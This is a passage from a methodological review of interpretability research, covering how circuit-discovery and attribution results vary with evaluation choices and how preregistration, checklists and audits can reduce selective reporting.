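| Ablation | 7 |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 |
| Prompt wording | 2 |
| Random seed, which picks the prompts | 5 |

Two of the seven ablations don't use a corrupted prompt, so combining them with all four kinds of corruption would only produce duplicates. That leaves 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption, and 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Each search can be scored with any of four metrics and three thresholds, which gives 18,480 variants. One search objective crashed in the library's code, which reduced the total to 15,840.

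A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. It recorded whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale measured disagreement with the flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen variants lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of variants, n is the number that lead to a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. In the example with nine variants, six favour A and three favour B, so F = 1 − (30 + 6) / 72 = 50 per cent.

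For the circuits, the flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 per cent of the variants, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5 per cent. A regulator could receive either statement about the same model doing the same task. A coarser statement for people affected by a decision had only two possible answers, but it still flipped in 39.5 per cent of pairs.

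Mahale then held one thing fixed at a time:

| Held fixed | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Of the seven choices, the metric matters most, but most of the disagreement would remain even if every paper used the same metric. Circuit size, which results from the other choices, matters far more than the metric. When Mahale both fixed the size and removed it from the statement, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. This exceeded the 20 per cent limit set in advance, so the main conclusion still held.

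Other conclusions depended on how circuit size was handled. When all sizes were pooled, the circuits looked less stable than random circuits of the same sizes. When size was held fixed, they looked more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5 per cent compared with 42.3 per cent for the random circuits. Mahale also found that the statements differed more than the circuits' behaviour did, but at six of the ten sizes the gap was smaller than the threshold set for it.

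A weakness in the analysis affects even the 27 per cent. A third of the surviving variants, 2,492 of 7,561, produced circuits of only ten connections. Circuits this small were right about 51 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing between two names. They probably survived because of the metric. Comprehensiveness, which here removes the circuit, rejected only 13 of its 3,960 variants, while sufficiency, which keeps only the circuit, rejected 78 per cent. A competent reviewer might accept each setting but still deny that a circuit explains a task it can't do.

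At the other extreme, all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement. This agreement is uninformative because random circuits of those sizes, which touch every component in the model, led to it too. The overall flip rate of 27 per cent is mostly an average of about 45 per cent among the tiny circuits and zero among the huge ones. The rate among circuits with 20 to 2,000 connections, which ranged from 34 to 58 per cent, is better evidence of instability, though it comes from fewer than a third of the circuits.

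Fixing one choice at a time can also miss the effect of fixing two together. Mahale attributes 78.8 per cent of the variation in circuit size to the interaction between the ablation and the corrupted prompts. Since size has such a large effect on the statements, a standard that specified both might remove much more disagreement than one that specified only one of them, but Mahale didn't report that combination. The study also leaves out optimal ablation, because the library lacks it, and Mahale had not yet run a planned repetition on a second model when the preprint appeared.

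### Resampling the prompts

Even an author who fixes every setting may find a different circuit with different prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures how much circuits vary in this way in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. It uses the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats, to make a new dataset of the same size. The researchers made 100 such datasets, searched for a circuit in each, and compared the circuits in pairs with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each with that index would share about 72.

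Part of the variation is real. The researchers computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2, and its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With a fast approximation called edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The average effect can still be estimated. If a connection's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. But even a small error matters when a search has to keep or drop each connection, because it can move a borderline connection across the cut-off.

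The Jaccard index was higher for new datasets from the same generator (0.79) and for paraphrased prompts (0.80). The study didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement task, in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb, so these averages don't show that paraphrasing is safer than resampling. The circuits for that task had some of the highest error rates on the instruction-tuned Llama model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the two sources of variation, arguing that differences between individual prompts are largely benign, whereas prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits.

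Changing the settings had larger effects than changing the data. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven search configurations each produced a circuit for the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to continue a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. The Jaccard indices between the most typical circuit's connections and those of the other six ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. Yet six of the seven circuits performed almost equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts.

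For the "John and Mary" task, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. Like Mahale's smallest circuits, these are poor explanations of the model, so it is hard to learn much about good explanations from how they vary.

As a tentative minimum standard, the paper suggests counting a circuit as stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This standard is easy to apply and would expose many fragile results, but it assumes that two circuits with different connections are different explanations.

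### Whether different circuits can support one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests that assumption with a copying task. The model is given a random sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The researchers made four versions of the task, each with words of a different frequency, and a control version with a natural mixture. They extracted three circuits for each version in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in all. They used the search algorithm ACDC, which removes connections one at a time as long as the output hardly changes.

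The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same version averaged a Jaccard index of only 0.39, and two from different versions averaged 0.37. A researcher who compared only the connections might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

The researchers therefore tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections that appeared in all five versions, then added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the version where the added connections had been found, and by 73 points on the others. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. The researchers also took the model's internal state from a prompt in one frequency range and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output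 followed the inserted state at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same range.

To check that the tests don't always find circuits interchangeable, the researchers trained small models on a task with two known mechanisms. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to give a memorised answer. Circuits for the two mechanisms had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and connections specific to one gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built for the purpose.

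The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. That is plausible, and the gap mostly reversed on a second task where the sizes followed no such pattern. Still, a circuit whose accuracy drops 20 points on slightly different inputs is at best an incomplete account of the mechanism.

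Mahale anticipated the objection that different circuits might all do the same thing, and checked whether they were right on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable. This argument is weak for the smallest circuits, because two circuits that are both guessing will agree only by chance, whatever connections they contain. The largest circuits were about 95 per cent accurate and agreed on 92 per cent of prompts. Their kappa was also low, but when errors are so few, a low kappa mostly means that the circuits fail on different prompts, which could also happen with two incomplete copies of one mechanism.

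The search method probably accounts for some of the conflict. Mahale and the resampling study both relied on fast approximations that score each connection separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tried one of these. At the same circuit size, the approximation's accuracy in the largest model was 2 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for ACDC, because connections chosen separately may not join up into a working circuit. The finding that different circuits are interchangeable therefore applies to repeated runs of one good procedure on varied inputs, and doesn't show that changing the procedure is harmless.

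Different circuits can support the same claim if it is about the mechanism rather than the list of connections. In the copying task, almost all the attention heads known to perform copying were in the shared core. An author could report with some confidence that the model copies using those heads, but not that a particular set of 2,000 connections is the circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* recommends that authors be this precise by stating which subgraph they report, the pruning threshold, and the level at which they compare circuits.

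The proposed Jaccard index standard of 0.8 would be misleading here. None of the five models reached it between repeated extractions, although the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's test data. The smallest model came closest, at 0.795, but was by far the worst at the task. Functional tests, which check how well each circuit performs on data used to find another, are a better criterion for claims about mechanisms.

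Parekh, in *The Parliament in the Model*, recommends running the search under many configurations and looking for the parts that remain stable. The researcher still has to choose how many configurations a part must appear in to count as stable. In the largest Pythia model, the connections that appeared in all five versions kept only 14 per cent of the circuit's accuracy, while those that appeared in at least three kept nearly all of it. A stable part may also not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that most of each circuit is shared between tasks, so a component that appears in every variant may have a general function that does little to explain the task being studied.

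### Objections to running everything

The most obvious objection is that someone has to choose which variants are defensible. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact* (2025) notes that an author can selectively add or omit variants. In the small MNIST example, Saliency had a better average rank than LRP. If an author tested three strengths of blurring and one kind of noise, and all three strengths ranked the methods in the same order, the average rank would be 0.17 for LRP and 0.25 for Saliency. The author could present the extra variants as thoroughness.

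The tutorial's approach is to let a group of researchers propose the set, and Mahale's is to take every option from published work. Both still involve judgement, because a group can share a habit and a published option can be a bad one. But manipulating a list that readers can see is harder than leaving out a result they don't know exists. A specification curve also helps, because readers could easily spot three nearly identical kinds of blurring in its lower panel. The author could also give each family of options equal weight, so that adding more kinds of blurring would not change that family's total weight.

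A second worry is that an average mixes good variants with bad ones. In one of the ten models with known circuits, zero ablation usually ranked the wrong circuit above the right one, and mean ablation never did. Averaging the two would have been less accurate than using mean ablation alone. This is a strong argument against reporting only an average, and a reason to screen variants strictly. It is a weaker argument against showing the whole distribution, because a reader who knows that zero ablation is unreliable can ignore those results. If the author had reported only one ablation, the reader would have had to trust that it was the right one.

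The underspecification argument implies that a flip rate may count answers to different questions as a disagreement, as when a method consistently wins on sufficiency and loses on comprehensiveness. Authors can avoid this by running a separate multiverse for each claim and varying only the settings that shouldn't affect it. For a claim about sufficiency, they would vary the group size and perhaps the baseline but keep the metric fixed. Mahale's grid combines both metrics, so some of the 14 points that disappear when the metric is fixed may reflect different questions. The other 59 points can't come from mixing metrics, although different ablations may also test different things.

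The most practical objection is computing time. Six choices with three options each give 3⁶ = 729 variants. This is manageable for heat maps of digits, where three methods, 1,000 images and 28 steps would take about 61 million runs of a very small network. Circuits take far longer. The 75 circuits in the copying study took about 736 hours on graphics processors, or nearly ten hours each, so 729 separate searches would take about 7,000 hours.

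But many variants don't need a new search. Mahale obtained 15,840 variants from 1,320 searches because the metric and the threshold are applied only after a search is done. If two of the six choices can also be made after the search, 729 variants require 81 searches.

### A minimum report

An author who can't run the full set can run a planned subset. Changing one choice at a time from the usual setting takes 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 runs. This shows which choices matter individually but misses interactions, such as the one between ablation and corrupted prompts. Adding every combination of two changes brings the total to 73 runs.

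A random sample is better for estimating how often a method wins. With 60 of the 729 variants, the estimate would usually be within about 12 percentage points of the true share. The sample would also have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one variant from any given group that makes up 5 per cent of the set. These figures assume a random draw and may not hold if the author picks the 60 variants by hand.

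For a comparison of explanation methods, a useful minimum would contain:

- the claim under test and the metric that tests it;
- every choice and option considered, with a reason for each exclusion that doesn't depend on the scores;
- the number of variants run, including those that crashed or gave no result;
- the share of variants in which the favoured method comes first, together with its median and worst results;
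- the settings that reverse the ranking.

A circuit paper also needs repeated searches. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. The author should test each circuit on the data used to find the others and report its accuracy next to the full model's. Mahale's flip rate would have been more informative about the explanations someone might file if the pool had excluded circuits that could hardly do the task.

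## Preregistration, checklists and justifying the metric in advance

An author who runs only some of the defensible metrics has to justify leaving out the rest, and the reasons should not depend on the scores. Readers usually have only the author's word that they don't. For example, an author might exclude blurring because it leaves the digit legible. That reason sounds equally plausible whether the author thought of it before the evaluation or after blurring had ranked the new method last. A dated preregistration gives readers evidence of which came first.

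### A specimen for one circuit

A registered plan for a faithfulness evaluation has to state the claim, the metric, the baseline or ablation, the data and how to combine the results. It also has to name a result that would count against the claim, or the author could read any score as support. Nobody can register a list of connections before finding it, so the plan for a circuit comes after the search and before the test. This invented specimen concerns the "John and Mary" task:

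| Item | Registered entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The 400 connections in the attached file are enough for GPT-2 small to choose the right name. The plan does not claim that the model needs them. |
| Earlier runs | On the 500 prompts used for the search, the circuit recovered 91 per cent with mean ablation and 78 per cent with resampling. The author tried no other variants. |
| Test data | 1,000 new prompts from the attached generator, with names that the search prompts did not contain |
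| Ablation | Replace each connection outside the circuit with its mean over 1,000 further prompts from the same templates, separately at each word position |
| Metric | Logit difference between the two names |
| Aggregation | Divide the circuit's mean by the full model's mean. Exclude no prompts. Also report the share of prompts with a recovery between 50 and 150 per cent. |
| Result against the claim | A recovery below 80 or above 120 per cent, or fewer than 70 per cent of prompts in the range |
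| Secondary test | The same evaluation with resampling, reported whatever the outcome |
| Departures | Log each change with its date, its reason and whether the author had seen the affected result. Report the registered analysis as well. |

Most rows remove a choice that has changed published scores. For example, the aggregation row prevents the author from averaging percentages, a choice that substantially raised the original circuit's score. The range of scores on single prompts would show whether a circuit matches the model only on average.

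The limits of 80 and 120 per cent are arbitrary, and 85 and 115 would be as easy to defend, but a fixed limit is still useful. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies small transformers, argues that when a claim misses its registered limit, it has failed in a specific way and nobody can quietly restate it in a weaker form.

### What a pilot run gives away

The row on earlier runs shows the specimen's main weakness. The author knew that the circuit scored 91 per cent with mean ablation and 78 per cent with resampling, then registered mean ablation as the main test with a lower limit of 80. The new prompts can show whether the circuit works for other names, but not whether mean ablation was a fair choice. Without this row, a reader would not know that the choice was open to question.

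As with noise and blurring on MNIST, the more favourable of the two ablations may score better again on new data. Registration after a pilot therefore protects against chance results but not against choosing a convenient metric.

Disclosing pilot work helps, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a registration template that covers it for a neighbouring field, behavioural experiments on language models. The template requires researchers to state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro doesn't regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct, but readers should know about it. Researchers can still lie in their answers, though this is riskier for them than leaving the information out.

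The template also requires authors to list every model in advance and report results for all of them. Vaccaro shows why with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Authors could likewise test a circuit in many models and report only the three in which it holds.

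Some pilots reveal little about the result. An author can check, without scoring the favoured circuit, that the full model performs the task, that the replacement values delete the names, and that random circuits score badly. Vaccaro also allows staged plans, in which the researcher states beforehand what they will do after each possible pilot result. In a circuit study, for example, the researcher might plan to drop any sentence template on which the full model is right less than 90 per cent of the time.

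A second solution is to register all the variants and a rule for combining them, so that the pilot can't influence which one the author reports. Mahale did this for the multiverse of "John and Mary" circuits.

### Interpretability studies that used preregistration

Machine-learning researchers tried preregistration at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted proposals without results, then ran the experiments if reviewers accepted their proposals.

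A limited search found nine interpretability studies that call themselves preregistered, all from 2026. Two other papers come close. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) has registered plans, but it compares representations across models rather than explaining one model. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes design choices fixed before anyone read the test data, but it doesn't call this preregistration. The search will have missed some studies, so nine is a minimum and doesn't show what share of the field preregisters.

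Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, makes registration part of a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate:

1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers the criterion for judging it, and only then generates the test data.
2. **Intervene.** The researcher alters the mechanism inside the network, with controls and at several strengths.
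3. **Validate.** The researcher tests whether the claim still holds under unfamiliar conditions, without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied preregistration to a mechanism in small recurrent networks. On 300 newly trained networks, the prediction scored 0.97 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed their registered thresholds. If Bugaud had published only the two that passed, readers would not have known about the 13 failures. Results on new networks are also harder to predict from a pilot than results on new prompts, but few researchers can train 300 copies of a large language model.

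Failed predictions are common among the nine. Mahale predicted that circuits would be about as stable as random ones, and rejected this when the two differed clearly. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), on the geometry of features in the language model Gemma, reports the reverse of its main prediction. Authors who search for favourable variants would have reason to hide such results. But people who preregister may be unusually careful anyway, so these reports don't prove that preregistering made them more candid.

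The studies also show how to report departures from a registered plan. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) assigns every registered item one of four labels: reported as registered, tested differently, reported without a verdict, or not reported. The researchers disclose that they locked the plan when they already had one model's results. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) preregistered four of its five experiments. The researchers settled the analysis rules for the other one after data collection had begun, and they warn readers not to treat its result as preregistered evidence. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a plan written between a pilot on 40 neurons and an extension to 400, with wording prepared for three possible outcomes. It also lists the unregistered analyses.

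The dates are less reliable than the reporting. Several of the studies, including *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), keep the plan in their own code repository, and the search found none that named an outside registry. Git, the usual software for such repositories, lets users set the date of a change. Computational studies can also be quick enough for an author to run one, write a matching plan and run it again. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the preprint 12 August. Nothing suggests that Mahale did this, and the rejected hypothesis counts against it, but a public registry would have removed the doubt. It would also let readers see plans that an author registered and then abandoned.

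### When the registered metric is a bad one

Preregistration can commit researchers to a flawed metric. *HiPACE* (2026) studies what happens in language models when a specific sparse feature takes over from a general one. The preregistered metric gave a correlation of +0.41, but the researchers had predicted a negative one. They traced this result to the metric's dependence on the number of features in a family of related features. They then developed a different statistic on one part of the data, froze the procedure, and tested it on families they had not yet scored.

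The researchers kept the original result in the paper as a failed prediction, so readers can judge both results. The second test is still weaker evidence than a registered one. If the first measure had given the predicted sign, the researchers might never have looked for a flaw in it, which makes this a forking path in Gelman and Loken's sense. Using new families guards against a chance result, but the new statistic may differ systematically from the old one in a way that happens to favour the theory. The researchers therefore have to justify the new statistic by the argument about family size, which readers can check without knowing which result the researchers wanted.

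Mahale's plan also contained a weak rule, the cut-off that let through so many tiny circuits scored by comprehensiveness. Mahale had noticed in a trial of six searches that the rule treated the metrics unevenly, and disclosed this before locking the plan, but kept the rule. Mahale could have changed it then without any drawback, but changing it after the results were in would have looked like manipulation, even if the new rule had been better.

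Researchers can catch some faults earlier by testing the metric on cases with known answers. *From Plato to Aristotle* required six such checks on artificial data before any analysis of real data, and the code passed four. One failure was trivial: a fit explained 99.78 per cent of the variance when the plan required 99.9. In the other, an estimator missed a known value by up to 0.057, when the plan allowed 0.02. The researchers amended the plan and chose a replacement from at most four estimators they had listed beforehand. The equivalent for a circuit metric would be checking that it ranks the true circuit of a compiled or specially trained model above its rivals. That check would have shown zero ablation failing in the worst of the ten models that Geng and colleagues studied.

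### Checklists and audits

Checklists require less planning than registration because authors can complete them after the study. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* has ten items. Item R8 requires a sanity check, such as randomizing the model's weights and checking that the attribution changes. R9 requires at least one faithfulness metric and at least one stability metric.

An author can satisfy R9 by reporting whichever faithfulness metric favors the new method. The checklist also covers the baseline of the explanation method but not the baseline or step size of the metric. One of its two example answers, for an image classifier, gives an insertion score of 0.74 without the deletion score, the starting image or the number of steps. The other, for a credit model, gives an infidelity of 0.012 but no stability metric, so it doesn't meet R9. The checklist does little to prevent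 selection among metrics, but it would still improve many papers because an attribution is hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

Lin and Liu propose a rule that would make authors defend the metric. They distinguish validation, which shows what changed when a researcher intervened, from identification, the assumptions under which that change points to one particular mechanism. Their rule has five parts. Authors should:

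- state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

For the "John and Mary" circuit, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the circuit contains every route the model uses to do the task, the intervention doesn't activate parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Stating the third assumption lets a reviewer challenge the choice of metric, which could otherwise be treated as a technical detail.

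In Lin and Liu's audit of ten papers, six discussed such assumptions in part and four not at all. None contained a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three included some sensitivity analysis. The two papers that clearly separated validation from identification were both mainly critiques of existing methods. Some figures in the larger follow-up depend on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. For example, the number of papers that used a validation metric in place of stated assumptions is either 19 or 26 out of 30. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a compulsory section could become boilerplate. The rule also doesn't specify when the assumption must be written, so an author can first pick the metric that gives the best result and write the assumption afterwards.

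*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes broader reforms. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar result for a language model with random weights, whose activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on those activations did better than chance.

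The paper recommends comparing a finding with the result of the same analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism, such as a randomised network. Twenty randomised versions are enough to reach the usual 5 per cent level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/(20 + 1), or 4.8 per cent. It also recommends reporting uncertainty and saying whether other explanations fit equally well. The paper mentions preregistration only briefly, as one of several practices that would help results accumulate.

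A randomised comparison protects well against metrics that give anything a high score, such as those that ranked an edge detector highly. It protects less well against selective choice of metric, since a favoured method may beat the randomised version on every metric but beat its rivals on only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework has a similar limit. Authors must declare which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they considered and how they measured error, but they can still choose a combination that makes their explanation come out best.

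Auditing could continue after publication. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, start from two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and extensions too small for a paper, and where guidelines could develop. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

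Readers who compute a metric that a paper omitted could post their findings under that paper, but a critical result may arrive years after others have built on the work.

### When the use of an explanation settles the choice

An author can also justify a metric by the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues test the limits of this approach using adverse action notices, the letters in which United States lenders state their principal reasons for refusing credit. The rules require these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but they don't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons.

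The case concerns a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that uses B-Shap. B-Shap starts from the profile of an approved applicant and changes one factor at a time to the refused applicant's values, in every possible order. Each factor's contribution is its average effect on the risk score, and the notice names the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the legal setting justifies two of the choices behind this ranking: the approved profile and the way B-Shap divides effects that factors produce jointly.

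For the same model and applicant, the main reason for a high risk score can depend on which profile the applicant is compared with. In an invented example, the score falls by 1 point for each year of credit history and rises by 1 point for every 10 percentage points of the credit limit in use. The applicant has 2 years of history and uses 60 per cent of the limit. Applicants who only just qualify average 4 years and 30 per cent, so compared with them, the applicant's short history adds 2 points and heavy use adds 3. Compared with an excellent profile of 12 years and 20 per cent, the history adds 10 points and the use adds 4. The main reason is therefore heavy use in the first comparison and short history in the second.

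Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a profile near the approval line. The lender has to explain in the notice why it refused rather than approved, and should show applicants where they fell short. The official guidance also includes an example that compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. This last ground is weaker, because a second example in the guidance uses the average of all applicants. The bank's procedure allows a profile near the line, but its published illustration uses a more favourable one.

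The setting leaves the treatment of joint effects open. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to the risk score only when they occur together:

| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in the risk score if only this factor is corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
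| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no prompt to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor. This is a reason to rank factors by the last column.

But that ranking fails if the 4 points apply when either factor is bad. Correcting only one factor then changes nothing, so both would score zero, while B-Shap would still give each of them 2. The law doesn't specify how to rank joint effects, and the purposes of the notice support different answers.

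Even here, the setting determines only part of the metric. Shanklin and colleagues leave how to assess each comparison and how to combine them to future work. The partial answer is still valuable because the law existed before anyone computed a score, so the case for a profile near the approval line can't depend on which method it favours. But a lender could still exploit the open choices by looking at both rankings, sending the more convenient notice and citing whichever purpose fits it, unless it had recorded its choice beforehand.

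### Incentives and evidence from other sciences

Authors who preregister give up the chance to report a more favourable variant, and they gain little unless reviewers value the restraint. Vaccaro suggests that conferences ask whether a study was preregistered and, if not, why not, and that reviewers expect broader robustness tests from unregistered work. Conferences could also accept studies before the results are known, as the NeurIPS workshops tried to do. This removes the reward for a favourable result, whereas ordinary preregistration leaves authors free to abandon a study that goes badly.

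Some economists, quoted by Vaccaro, argue that registering a computational experiment has little benefit when the experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can search for a favourable variant just as cheaply. Vaccaro points to meta-analysis, where registration is widely endorsed even though researchers can re-analyse existing studies at almost no cost.

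Evidence that preregistration reduces selective reporting is mixed. Vaccaro cites early findings that preregistered studies in the social and behavioural sciences report smaller effects and more null results than others. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers who choose to preregister may also run larger studies or test less certain ideas, which could produce it too. *Preregistration in Practice* (Van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found neither smaller effects nor fewer positive results in the preregistered studies.
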